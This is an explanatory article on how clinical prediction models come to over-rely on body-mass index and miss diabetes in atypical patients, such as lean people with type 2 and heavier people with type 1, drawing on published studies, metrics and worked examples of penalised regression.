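# Shortcut features in clinical prediction: body-mass index, diabetes and patients with atypical presentations

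## Clinical prediction models, proxies and shortcuts

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that they have, or will later develop, a disease. These facts, such as age, blood pressure, a blood test result or a parent with the same illness, are called features. Doctors and health services use these models to decide whom to test, whom to treat, and which of two similar diseases a patient probably has. In diabetes, one of the most common features is body-mass index (BMI), an easily obtained measure of weight relative to height. A model can rely so heavily on a feature like this that it works for most people but predicts poorly for those in whom that feature is unusual for their disease.

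A model that relies on BMI can fail patients whose BMI is normal as well as those whose BMI is high, as two invented cases show. A woman of 68 with a BMI of 22 has undiagnosed type 2 diabetes and feels well. A model that estimates diabetes risk mainly from BMI gives her a low probability, and nobody orders a blood test. A man of 45 with a BMI of 32 has just fallen ill with type 1 diabetes. A model that classifies new cases of diabetes mainly by BMI gives him a low probability of type 1, and he may go home with tablets when he needs insulin. Both patients are atypical because she has type 2 diabetes without a high BMI, while he has type 1 with a BMI more typical of type 2.

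### BMI and diabetes

BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so a person of 70 kg and 1.75 m has a BMI of about 22.9. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on preventive care, counts 25 or more as overweight and 30 or more as obesity, though a lower cut-off may suit people of Asian ancestry. BMI is a proxy, an easy measurement used in place of a harder one, in this case body fat. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025), a statistics paper on using predicted values as data, describes BMI as a prediction of unobserved body fat that neither separates fat from lean tissue nor shows where the fat lies. BMI correlates strongly with body fat measured by X-ray scan (DXA), but its errors are systematic, and the paper argues that they may not cancel out when researchers average over many people.

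Doctors diagnose diabetes from glucose in the blood. The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) accepts any of these results:

- HbA1c, which reflects average glucose over roughly the past two to three months, of 6.5% or more
- fasting plasma glucose of 126 mg/dL or more
- plasma glucose of 200 mg/dL or more two hours after a standard glucose drink
- a random plasma glucose of 200 mg/dL or more in someone with classic symptoms or a hyperglycaemic crisis

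The diagnosis requires two abnormal results unless the high glucose is unmistakable. Weight is not one of the criteria, but it can affect the earlier decision about whom to test. The Task Force's 2021 recommendation covers adults aged 35 to 70 without symptoms only if they have overweight or obesity, so it excludes the 68-year-old woman. The Association would test her because it advises screening everyone from the age of 35.

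Type 1 diabetes accounts for 5–10% of cases. It results from an immune attack on the cells that make insulin and usually leads to an absolute lack of insulin. In type 2, which accounts for 90–95%, the body responds poorly to insulin and gradually makes too little to compensate. Type 2 patients usually start with tablets or changes in diet and exercise, but type 1 patients need insulin quickly, because without it they risk ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Both types occur at every age, but type 1 makes up less than 5% of all diabetes in adults over 30, according to *Frequency and phenotype of type 1 diabetes in the first six decades* (2018). A doctor who guesses type 2 for every patient over 30 will therefore nearly always be right.

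### How a model learns and how researchers score it

To train a model, researchers collect records of past patients. Each record holds the features and a label, the recorded answer that the model should learn to predict. A common method is logistic regression. With two features it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × age + c × BMI,

where p is the probability of the disease. The fitting procedure picks the values of a, b and c that make the recorded labels most probable. Nothing in it depends on why a feature goes with the label; a feature earns its weight by helping to reproduce the answers in the records. The researchers then test the finished formula on patients it has not seen, preferably from somewhere else.

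Lynam, McDonald and colleagues (2019), in *Development and validation of multivariable clinical diagnostic models*, built a model to distinguish type 1 from type 2 diabetes in white European adults diagnosed between 18 and 50. Its simplest version uses only age at diagnosis and BMI. The researchers counted a person as having type 1 if they had started insulin within three years of diagnosis and had a very low level of C-peptide, a substance the body releases along with its own insulin. Of the 1,352 people in the training data, 179 met that definition.

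The clinic flags a patient only if the predicted risk is above a threshold. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Lynam and colleagues published for their two-feature model, and are approximate because of rounding.

| Threshold for flagging type 1 | Type 1, flagged | Type 1, missed | Type 2, flagged | Type 2, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 152 | 27 | 246 | 927 |
| 50% | 88 | 91 | 23 | 1,150 |

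Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. It is 85% (152 of 179) at the lower threshold and 49% at the higher one. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model does not flag, which is 79% at the lower threshold and 98% at the higher one. Raising the threshold prevents false alarms for more than 200 people with type 2, but the model then misses another 64 people with type 1. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, does not show this trade-off. It rises from 80% to about 91% at the higher threshold, although the model now misses half of the people with type 1. Classifying everyone as type 2 would give an accuracy of 87%.

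The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model scores a random person with the disease above a random person without it. It does not depend on a threshold, and 0.5 amounts to guessing. The two-feature model reached 0.90, and 0.87 in a separate group of 582 patients from the Oxford area. BMI alone reached 0.83 and age alone 0.82. An earlier review by Shields and colleagues, *Can clinical features be used to differentiate type 1 from type 2*, had found BMI to be the weakest of the significant predictors when studies used simple cut-offs. These AUCs are good, but many of the pairs behind them are easy to order. The median age at diagnosis was 27 for type 1 and 44 for type 2, and the median BMI was 26 for type 1 and 34 for type 2. A model can order nearly all such pairs correctly and still be wrong about every heavy 45-year-old man with type 1.

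Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 of them have the disease. The models of Lynam and colleagues were well calibrated in the training data, and in the Oxford group they overestimated type 1 only slightly. But good calibration does little for the man of 45. A model that uses only age and BMI must give the same probability to everyone who shares his, including people who are losing weight fast or whose blood contains the antibodies typical of type 1. Even if that low probability is accurate for the group as a whole, it can be far too low for him. His case is also not unusual. In *Type 1 diabetes defined by severe insulin deficiency occurs after 30 years* (2019), Thomas, Lynam and colleagues studied 123 people who developed type 1 after 30 and found a median age at diagnosis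 of 44. Only 41% had a BMI below 25.

Errors of this sort tend to occur in patients with a recognisable profile. Lynam and colleagues found features associated with type 2 in six patients who had type 1 diabetes despite a predicted probability below 16%. They offered the model as an aid to clinical judgement, and proposed that doctors use the probability itself, with no fixed threshold, to decide who needs an antibody test. One weakness of the study is that the researchers weighed participants at a study visit, often years after diagnosis. BMI may separate the types better when a doctor measures it at diagnosis.

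### A mark on an X-ray and a real risk factor

The best-known case of a model using the wrong evidence involves a cue with no medical meaning, the hospital where an X-ray was taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions. Pneumonia labels were attached to 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

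A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It could use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the team built artificial training sets. Making the hospital a stronger predictor of pneumonia raised the network's score on images from these two hospitals and lowered it on images from Indiana. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rates were 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641.

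Gaining 20 kg can change a patient's metabolism, whereas moving the metal token has no effect on a patient's lungs. The Task Force calls overweight and obesity the strongest risk factors for type 2 diabetes, and the American Diabetes Association states that excess weight by itself causes some resistance to insulin. But BMI does not show where the body stores fat, and some people below the overweight range carry it around the abdomen, in the liver or in muscle, where it matters for diabetes.

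Zech and colleagues also described a case closer to that of BMI. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. This cue has a medical basis and could work in every hospital, but in each one the network would still miss patients who arrive in the emergency department with a collapsed lung and no tube.

### What counts as a shortcut

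*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. In its toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons on pictures in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, so no test with that layout could have exposed the rule, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that the "intended solution", the rule a model ought to learn, is in the eye of the beholder.

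Later writers define shortcuts differently, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) restricts shortcuts to cues that predict the answer in the training data but have no causal relation to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper from outside medicine, gives a similar definition in terms of probability, dividing the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but it carries none once the model is in use. The metal token fits both definitions, but BMI fits neither because it has a causal link to type 2 diabetes and still predicts the disease in the clinic.

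In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) studied age, which can cause disease and can also mislead a model. They treated the influence of such an attribute on a model as the sum of a biological effect, which may improve predictions, and a shortcut effect, which may do harm. They therefore redefined shortcut learning as an effect of the attribute that "does not considerably improve performance" but affects fairness, by which they meant equal performance across groups of patients. The user decides what counts as a considerable improvement. Their test for shortcut learning varies how strongly a model encodes the attribute and measures how fairness changes. Under this definition, a true risk factor can be a shortcut, for example when a model gives it too much weight at the expense of more direct clinical evidence, which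 Brown and colleagues call stereotyping.

Whether BMI is a shortcut in diabetes prediction is therefore open to dispute. One argument against calling it a shortcut is that it improves performance considerably by most standards, reaching an AUC of 0.83 by itself, so a developer who removes it loses real information about most patients. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns of this in imaging, where forcing a model to ignore a variable can remove a true shortcut, a legitimate effect, or both. On this view, the model gets the lean woman and the heavy man wrong because it lacks information about them, and the remedy is a blood test.

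The argument for calling BMI a shortcut is that a rule based on it misclassifies lean people with type 2 diabetes and heavy people with type 1. Testing the rule on these patients is like moving the stars and moons in the example from Geirhos and colleagues, where a network had learned the shapes' positions instead of the shapes themselves. They also describe networks that recognise animals by the texture of their coat, which is a real property of the animal, and largely ignore its shape. A model that equates diabetes with heaviness makes the same kind of mistake. The relation between BMI and diabetes type can also change over time. As obesity becomes more common in the whole population, more people with type 1 have it too, so the American Diabetes Association advises that obesity should not rule out testing for type 1.

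Both sides are partly right, because whether BMI acts as a shortcut depends more on the model than on the feature. The two-feature formula of Lynam and colleagues does not include antibody results, so it cannot underweight them, and the cases it misses result from what its designers left out. If a model does include an antibody result or a record of rapid weight loss, but BMI still determines its output, then BMI is a dominant feature that other evidence rarely overrides. This reliance on BMI can fairly be called a shortcut in the broad sense of relying on a feature that predicts well on average but fails for identifiable patients or in new settings.

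## How one strong feature comes to dominate a prediction

Ordinary training can make a model depend on BMI even when its developers include other useful features. For example, in an invented population of 10,000 adults, 6,000 have a BMI of 25 or more, and 600 of them have diabetes. The other 4,000 are lean, and 120 of them have diabetes. Among the lean, 800 have a metabolic warning sign, such as abnormal blood fats. Diabetes affects 72 of these 800 and 48 of the other 3,200 lean people.

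The true risks are therefore 10% for heavier people, 9% for lean people with the sign and 1.5% for lean people without it. A clinic orders a blood test for anyone whose predicted risk is above 5%. A good model would flag all the heavier people and the 800 lean people with the sign.

### Training on average error

Clinical prediction models commonly learn by minimising their average error on past patients. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives the general rule, under which training selects the model f with the smallest value of

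(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n is the number of patients, xᵢ stands for the features of patient i, yᵢ is that patient's label, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In logistic regression the loss is −log(p) for a patient with the disease and −log(1 − p) for a patient without it. A predicted risk of 4% therefore costs 3.2 if the patient has diabetes and 0.04 if not. Every patient has the same weight in the average, so a small group has little influence on it.

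A model trained this way can perform well on indirect evidence alone. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites models that used only administrative data and records of what the care team did, from about 42.9 million hospital stays. These models had no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, but they performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

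For the invented population, the logistic formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × heavy + c × sign,

where "heavy" is 1 for a BMI of 25 or more and "sign" is 1 for a lean person with the warning sign. A formula that gives everyone the average risk of 7.2% has an average loss of 0.259. Adding BMI lowers it to 0.249, and adding the sign lowers it further to 0.244, so BMI removes about twice as much error as the sign. Without BMI, the sign would hardly help at all, because people with the sign have a risk of 9% and everyone else has a risk of 7%. A method that adds one feature at a time would choose BMI first.

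Minimising average error does not by itself make BMI dominant here. Fitting the formula to all 10,000 people gives a = −4.18, b = 1.99 and c = 1.87. These values reproduce the three true risks exactly, and the sign has nearly as large a weight as BMI. BMI comes to dominate when something prevents the model from using the sign to make a further small reduction in error.

The gain from adding more features can look negligible in practice. Kraus, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Data-Driven Allocation of Preventive Care With Application to Diabetes Mellitus Type II*, trained a model with 307 features on the records of 89,191 Israeli patients with prediabetes. SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features that produced it, showed that age, BMI and HbA1c mattered most. A version with only seven features did almost as well. Using the full model to allocate 10,000 preventive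 treatments a year would prevent an estimated 882 cases of diabetes, compared with 856 for the small one. A developer could reasonably accept that 3% loss to drop the other 300 features, but these totals don't show whether the loss falls mainly on atypical patients.

Neural networks can also neglect a weaker signal because they learn a stronger one first. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a small network trained on a task where the correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. A third input matches the answer in most examples. They proved that the network learns this easy input first, and exponentially fast. Once the network confidently classifies the examples where the easy input matches the answer, little error remains to drive further learning, and the true rule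 stays suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100% on those examples and 0% on the rest, even when there are enough examples to learn the true rule without the easy input.

The proof covers an extreme case, in which the minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When that share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the shortcut. Diabetes is closer to this second case, because lean people make up 17% of the cases in the invented population. A network with enough data and training might well learn the warning sign.

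### Penalties and scarce data

A model trained on few patients tends to fit chance patterns as well as real ones. *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression* explains that its predictions are then too extreme in new patients, with some risks too low and others too high. One remedy is to multiply all the weights by a shrinkage factor, which pulls predictions towards the mean. Another is regularisation, which penalises large weights during training. These methods usually improve predictions on average, but they can weaken a rare signal far more than a common one.

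The invented population allows an exact calculation for one common penalty, the lasso, which adds λ × (|b| + |c|) to the total loss. If λ is 39, the fitted formula predicts 39 too few cases both among heavier people and among lean people with the sign. It predicts 561 cases instead of 600 among heavier people, so their predicted risk falls from 10% to 9.4%. Among lean people with the sign, it predicts 33 cases instead of 72, and their predicted risk falls from 9% to about 4%. The weight on BMI shrinks to 46% of its original value, and the weight on the sign shrinks to 3%.

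That is a heavy penalty for 10,000 patients, but with 500 patients in the same proportions, a penalty of 2 has the same effect. A sample that size would contain three or four lean people with both the sign and diabetes, and chance alone often changes that number by about two. A developer with so little data would have good reason to choose a penalty of 2, because it also removes patterns that are only noise.

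Real prediction models face the same shortage. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, studied a formula for the risk of a foot ulcer within two years in people with diabetes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −3.81 + 1.11 × mono + 0.70 × pulse + 1.95 × history.

Each feature is 1 or 0. "Mono" is 1 if the patient cannot feel a thin filament pressed against the foot, "pulse" is 1 if at least one foot pulse is missing, and "history" is 1 if the patient has had an ulcer or an amputation. The formula gives a risk of 2% for a patient with none of these features and 49% for a patient with all three. About 2% of patients have all three.

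Under an established rule for sample size, developing this model required at least 453 participants. Riley and colleagues calculated that with 453, the 95% uncertainty interval around the 49% risk would run from 28% to 70%. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points or less for every combination of features would require 9,126 participants. The rule is meant to make predictions reliable for the population as a whole, so a training set can satisfy it and still leave the risks of patients with rare combinations very uncertain.

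Developers usually choose the strength of a penalty by testing which value predicts best in held-out patients, and this choice can favour a shortcut. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression with a core feature that determines the label and a spurious feature that is only correlated with the core one. With enough data and no penalty, the regression did not rely on the spurious feature on average. It did under a ridge penalty, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, because spreading weight over two correlated features gives a smaller sum than putting all of it on one.

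Bombari and Mondelli proved, under certain conditions on the data, that the penalty with the lowest error on new cases lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature still rises as the penalty increases. Some reliance helps as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. The proof assumes that the spurious feature adds nothing once the core feature is known, which isn't true of BMI. It therefore applies only to the part of the weight a model gives BMI that should go to correlated features, such as fat around the liver.

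### From a low score to a missed patient

The penalised model scores lean people with the sign at about 4%, although their true risk is 9%. This puts them below the threshold, so the model misses those who have the disease. The table compares this model with one that scores them at 9%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the disease.

| | Sign scored at 4% | Sign scored at 9% |
|---|---|---|
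| People flagged | 6,000 | 6,800 |
| Cases found, of 720 | 600 | 672 |
| Overall sensitivity | 83% | 93% |
| Sensitivity among lean people | 0% | 60% |
| Precision | 10% | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 45% | 38% |
| Overall AUC | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| AUC among lean people | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The penalised model flags none of the lean people, while the corrected one finds 72 more cases with almost no loss of precision. Accuracy falls because the extra blood tests include 728 people without diabetes. The AUC does not change because both models rank the three groups in the same order.

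*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer. Dividing every estimated risk by 100 would leave the model's AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

They also explain that a threshold implies how many false alarms a clinic will accept for each case it finds. A clinic that tests everyone above 5% accepts up to 19. Testing the lean people with the sign produces about ten false alarms per case, so by the clinic's own standard they should have the test. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting a measure that weighs false alarms against cases found, such as net benefit. In this example, net benefit is the number of cases found minus one nineteenth of the number of false alarms.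 It rises from 316 to 349 when the model scores the sign correctly.

An error matters more when the patient's risk is close to the treatment threshold. In the foot-ulcer example, doctors would offer preventive treatment above a risk of about 6%. The interval from 28% to 70% is wide, but all of it lies above 6%, so the decision would be the same throughout. Riley and colleagues found that a threshold of 20% would make decisions much less stable for patients with a true risk of 13%, and suggested about 1,224 participants for that case. Lean people with diabetes are vulnerable to errors near the threshold because their other risk factors often have to bring their predicted risk above it without any contribution from BMI.

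Selecting only the patients with the highest scores can also produce a group that is heavier than the people who fall ill. In the Israeli data, patients who later developed diabetes had an average BMI of 30.5 at their first record. When Kraus and colleagues used their model to choose 5,000 patients a year for preventive treatment, those patients had an average BMI of 34.6. Predicted risk was only part of the reason, because the selection also favoured patients who seemed likely to benefit from metformin, the drug on offer.

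### A model tested on 1.3 million people

This problem can be hard to detect from published results, as a study from July 2026 shows. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 15,685 participants in an American health survey that included physical examinations and blood tests. They used XGBoost, a method that adds together many small decision trees, with eight features, none of which needed a blood test. When they tested the model on 1,285,783 people from a telephone survey, the AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.717.

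Age had the largest average SHAP value (0.142), followed by BMI (0.098) and physical activity (0.067). These averages show that BMI had a strong influence across the population, but not whether other evidence could outweigh it in a lean person. Pall and colleagues also found an AUC of 0.735 in people of normal weight, 0.718 in overweight people and 0.698 in people with obesity. They concluded that the model served people with obesity worst, and called this alarming because these people are at greater risk of diabetes.

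The figures do not support that conclusion if the model is meant to decide whom to test. An AUC within the normal-weight group compares lean people only with one another, so it would be the same even if they all scored below the threshold. In the invented population, for example, the penalised model has an AUC of 0.71 among lean people, but the clinic tests none of them. Among heavier people the AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing, because they all have the same score, yet the clinic tests them all and finds all 600 cases.

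Calculating sensitivity separately for each BMI group, at a common threshold, would answer the question. Pall and colleagues reported sensitivity only for the whole test population, where it was 68.7%. They set the threshold with Youden's index, which maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object to this method because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity are equally important, which is almost never true in medicine.

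The two surveys also label diabetes differently. In the training survey, blood tests could reveal diabetes that nobody had diagnosed. In the telephone survey, people had diabetes only if they reported a doctor's diagnosis, so everyone with undiagnosed diabetes counted as healthy. The 68-year-old woman with a BMI of 22 would have answered no, so a low predicted risk would count as correct and a high one as a false alarm. Even sensitivity by BMI group would therefore describe only diagnosed cases, and it could look too high for lean people if doctors test them less often.

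### HbA1c as the dominant feature

A dominant feature can also be a direct measurement of the disease process. In an earlier example, *AutoPrognosis 2.0* (Imrie, Cebere and colleagues, 2022) presented software that builds prediction models automatically. The researchers tested it on UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 volunteers, by predicting who would develop diabetes within ten years. They compared it with QDiabetes, a set of risk scores already in clinical use. QDiabetes Model A has 16 features and needs no blood test, while Model C adds HbA1c. The researchers divided the volunteers at the median HbA1c of 4.69% and calculated the AUC for each group.

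| | Everyone | HbA1c below 4.69% | HbA1c of 4.69% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDiabetes Model A | 0.795 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
| QDiabetes Model C | 0.840 | 0.736 | 0.856 |
| AutoPrognosis 2.0 | 0.888 | 0.807 | 0.896 |

Adding HbA1c improved the score overall but made it worse for people whose HbA1c was low. Imrie and colleagues suggested that Model C relies too heavily on HbA1c. The narrow range of HbA1c values in this group would explain why the test adds little, but not why including it makes the score worse. Model C also has all the features of Model A, and could have matched it if HbA1c had less influence at low values. The weights of both scores come from other data, and one set may also suit the UK Biobank volunteers better than the other.

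HbA1c was also the most important feature in the model that AutoPrognosis built, yet that model had the highest AUC in both groups. Among people with low HbA1c, the model's predictions depended most on other features, including atrial fibrillation, waist size and BMI.

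## Diabetes missed in people of normal weight

Lean people with a warning sign, like those in the invented population, also exist in real populations. Surveys that test every participant's blood find people of normal weight (a BMI of 18.5 to 24.9) who have diabetes without knowing it. A model or guideline that relies on BMI tends to miss them because BMI doesn't measure several things that affect blood glucose.

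### What BMI leaves out

BMI does not distinguish fat from muscle. This matters because muscle takes up glucose from the blood, whereas fat around the organs is associated with insulin resistance. The problem grows with age. *Undiagnosed Diabetes in Metabolically Unhealthy Normal Weight Adults* (Pál and Sepsey, 2026) describes how older people lose muscle while their fat shifts from under the skin to inside the abdomen. A woman could therefore have a BMI of 22 at both age 30 and age 68, but handle glucose much less well at 68.

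Body scans show how often BMI misses excess fat. In *Diagnostic Performance of BMI and Waist Circumference in Detecting Excess Adiposity*, Lin, Tandar and colleagues (2026) compared BMI and waist size with DXA scans of 10,747 American adults aged 20 to 59. They defined excess fat as at least 30% body fat in men and 42% in women, and 36.4% of adults met this definition. The table shows how well two cut-offs identified these people: a BMI of 30 or more, and a waist of at least 102 cm in men or 88 cm in women.

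| | BMI: sensitivity | BMI: specificity | Waist: sensitivity | Waist: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 75% | 82% | 89% | 67% |
| Men | 70% | 82% | 81% | 80% |
| Women | 79% | 82% | 96% | 53% |
| White adults | 74% | 84% | 90% | 66% |
| Black adults | 88% | 73% | 94% | 62% |
| Asian adults | 38% | 93% | 58% | 87% |

The BMI cut-off missed a quarter of the people with excess fat, and more than 60% of Asian adults with excess fat. The waist cut-off missed fewer but flagged many more people without excess fat. Most of this difference comes from the choice of cut-offs, since the AUC was nearly the same for BMI (0.876) and waist size (0.882). In men, however, measuring the waist identified clearly more of those with excess fat, with very few extra false alarms. For Asian adults, lowering the BMI cut-off to 27.5 worked about as well as measuring the waist, with a sensitivity of 62%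 and a specificity of 84%.

Nobody in this study was over 59, so it provides little evidence about muscle loss in old age. *Body mass index for the assessment of adiposity* (2026) covers 330 healthy Greek women aged 20 to 85. By BMI, 40.3% of them had obesity, but by scan 72% did, and the gap was widest in women over 80. The scan figure is high partly because the researchers set the obesity threshold at 35% body fat, while Lin and colleagues used 42% for women.

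Totals can hide such errors. In *The WHO BMI System Misclassifies Weight Status in Adults* (2025), a study of 1,351 Italians aged 18 to 98, 58.3% had normal weight by BMI and 57.2% had normal body fat by scan, but the two methods differed considerably in which people they classified as normal.

Even a perfect measure of body fat would not be enough to predict diabetes. Excess fat contributes mainly to insulin resistance, but the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards define type 2 diabetes by a progressive loss of adequate insulin secretion. A lean person whose pancreas makes too little insulin can develop diabetes without much insulin resistance, and a waist measurement or body-fat scan would not reveal the insulin shortage.

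### How many people are missed

Pál and Sepsey looked for undiagnosed diabetes in American adults of normal weight. They used data for 2017 to March 2020 from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which combines interviews with physical examinations and blood tests. They divided people by whether they had at least two of four metabolic abnormalities: high triglycerides (a type of blood fat), low HDL cholesterol, high blood pressure and a large waist. Among those who did, 4.84% had an HbA1c or fasting glucose in the diabetic range but had never received a diagnosis, compared with 1.28% of the rest.

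These percentages are based on very few cases. The 95% interval for the first runs from 1.20% to 8.47%, and for the second from −0.01% to 2.57%, which includes impossible negative values. People with the abnormalities were also older, with 49% of them 60 or over compared with 22% of the rest. After adjustment for age and other characteristics, their odds of undiagnosed diabetes were 2.35 times as high, but the interval of 0.57 to 9.68 is compatible with no difference.

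Age and ethnicity were stronger predictors in the same analysis. The odds were 20.9 times as high at ages 40 to 59 as at ages 20 to 39, and 6.1 times as high in Asian adults as in White adults. Both results were statistically significant, but their confidence intervals (2.57 to 170 and 1.32 to 28.2) are too wide to show how large the effects are.

Pál and Sepsey recommend a blood test for people of normal weight who have two or more of the abnormalities. By their own figures, this would leave out nearly three quarters of the undiagnosed cases, although the wide intervals apply to this estimate too. About 5.3 million Americans are in the group with abnormalities and 54.6 million are in the group that seems healthy, so the two percentages correspond to roughly 260,000 and 700,000 undiagnosed cases.

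*The impact of population-level HbA1c screening on reducing diabetes diagnostic delay* (Young, McGovern and colleagues, 2022), a much larger British study, shows what happens when a clinic uses BMI to decide whom to test. It used data from UK Biobank, which measured volunteers' HbA1c when they joined but did not send the results to them or their doctors. Of 166,846 people aged 40 to 70 without diagnosed diabetes, 1,703 (1.0%) had an HbA1c in the diabetic range. The researchers then worked out how many of these people different screening rules would have found. They tested simple rules based on age or BMI and three risk scores: the Leicester Risk Score, the American Diabetes Association's Risk Test and the Finnish FINDRISC.

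| Who has a blood test | People tested per case found | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 40 to 70 | 98 | 0% |
| Age 60 or over | 77 | 44.8% |
| BMI of 30 or more | 39 | 41.5% |
| Leicester score of 16 or more | 48 | 15.7% |
| Risk Test score of 5 or more | 51 | 23.3% |
| FINDRISC of 12 or more | 49 | 30.2% |
| FINDRISC of 15 or more | 37 | 64.4% |

Testing only people with a BMI of 30 or more is efficient, but it misses over 40% of people with undiagnosed diabetes. Many of those missed are overweight rather than lean. A quarter of everyone with undiagnosed diabetes had a BMI below 28.1, so about two fifths of those missed must have had a BMI between 28.1 and 30.

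The risk scores combine BMI with other features, such as age and family history, and most of them miss fewer cases. They still work less well for people without obesity, detecting 19% to 82% of cases with a BMI below 30, compared with 48% to 100% of cases with a BMI of 30 or more, depending on the score and cut-off. Based on the published counts, a clinic that tested everyone with a BMI below 30 would need about 183 tests to find each case. People without obesity also received their diagnosis later in ordinary care, so they appeared healthy in their medical records for longer.

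In *Socio-behavioral determinants of undiagnosed type 2 diabetes in middle-aged adults*, Alrossies, Alsubaie and colleagues (2026) tested 200 outpatients aged 35 to 45 in Peshawar, Pakistan. They found 29 cases of undiagnosed diabetes, none in people with a BMI below 25, and took this as support for guidelines that start testing at a BMI of 25, or 23 in Asian populations.

The study is too small to support that conclusion. The participants' mean BMI was 28.1, with a standard deviation of 3.4, which suggests that only about 36 of them were below 25. Finding no cases among 36 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. If the rate were 4.84%, as in the American group with metabolic abnormalities, a sample of this size would contain no cases about one time in six. Everyone in the study was also under 46, so it cannot show whether the conclusion holds for a woman of 68.

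Alrossies and colleagues also built a model from BMI, physical activity, smoking and diet. It missed 10 of the 29 participants who had diabetes. They suggested that people with a low predicted risk could safely put off a glucose test because 93.3% of them did not have diabetes, but 85.5% of all participants did not have it either.

### Why American guidance still uses BMI

The US Preventive Services Task Force still limits routine diabetes screening by BMI. It suggests a possible cut-off of 23 instead of 25 for Asian Americans, and starting before age 35 for people with a family history of diabetes or from groups with high rates of it. Some commenters on its 2021 draft asked it to include all adults, or everyone with any risk factor, but it kept the BMI limit.

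The evidence that screening improves health is limited. The Task Force found two trials, with about 20,000 and 5,000 participants, that compared screening with no screening. Neither found fewer deaths over roughly ten years, which may have been too short to show a benefit. Better evidence comes from a British trial of people with newly diagnosed diabetes, in which intensive glucose control reduced deaths by 13% over 20 years. A lean person whose diabetes is diagnosed late could miss this benefit.

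Screening also finds people with prediabetes, whose BMI affects which treatment is worthwhile. In a large American prevention trial, metformin reduced new cases of diabetes by 53% among people with a BMI of 35 or more, but by only 3% among those with a BMI of 22 to just under 30 (confidence interval from a 36% increase to a 30% reduction). Changes in diet and exercise worked regardless of BMI, so lean people with prediabetes can also benefit from testing.

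### Separate BMI thresholds for ethnic groups

If the same BMI carries a different risk of diabetes in different groups, a single screening cut-off will include some people and exclude others with the same risk. Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues (2022), in *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States*, calculated cut-offs that would correct for this. They fitted a logistic regression to NHANES data on 19,335 adults and found that 1.4% of White Americans aged 35 with a BMI of 25 had diabetes. They then looked for the BMI at which 35-year-olds in each other racial or ethnic group had the same rate.

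The starting ages in the table come from the American College of Physicians' *Tailoring diabetes screening by race, ethnicity may lead to earlier diagnosis* (2022), a summary of the study. They apply to people with a BMI of 25 or more.

| | Diabetes at age 35 and BMI 25 | Equivalent BMI (range) | Equivalent starting age |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 1.4% | 25 | 35 |
| Asian Americans | 3.8% | 20 (below 18.5 to 23) | 23 |
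| Hispanic Americans | 3.0% | 18.5 (below 18.5 to 24) | 25 |
| Black Americans | 3.5% | below 18.5 (below 18.5 to 23) | 21 |

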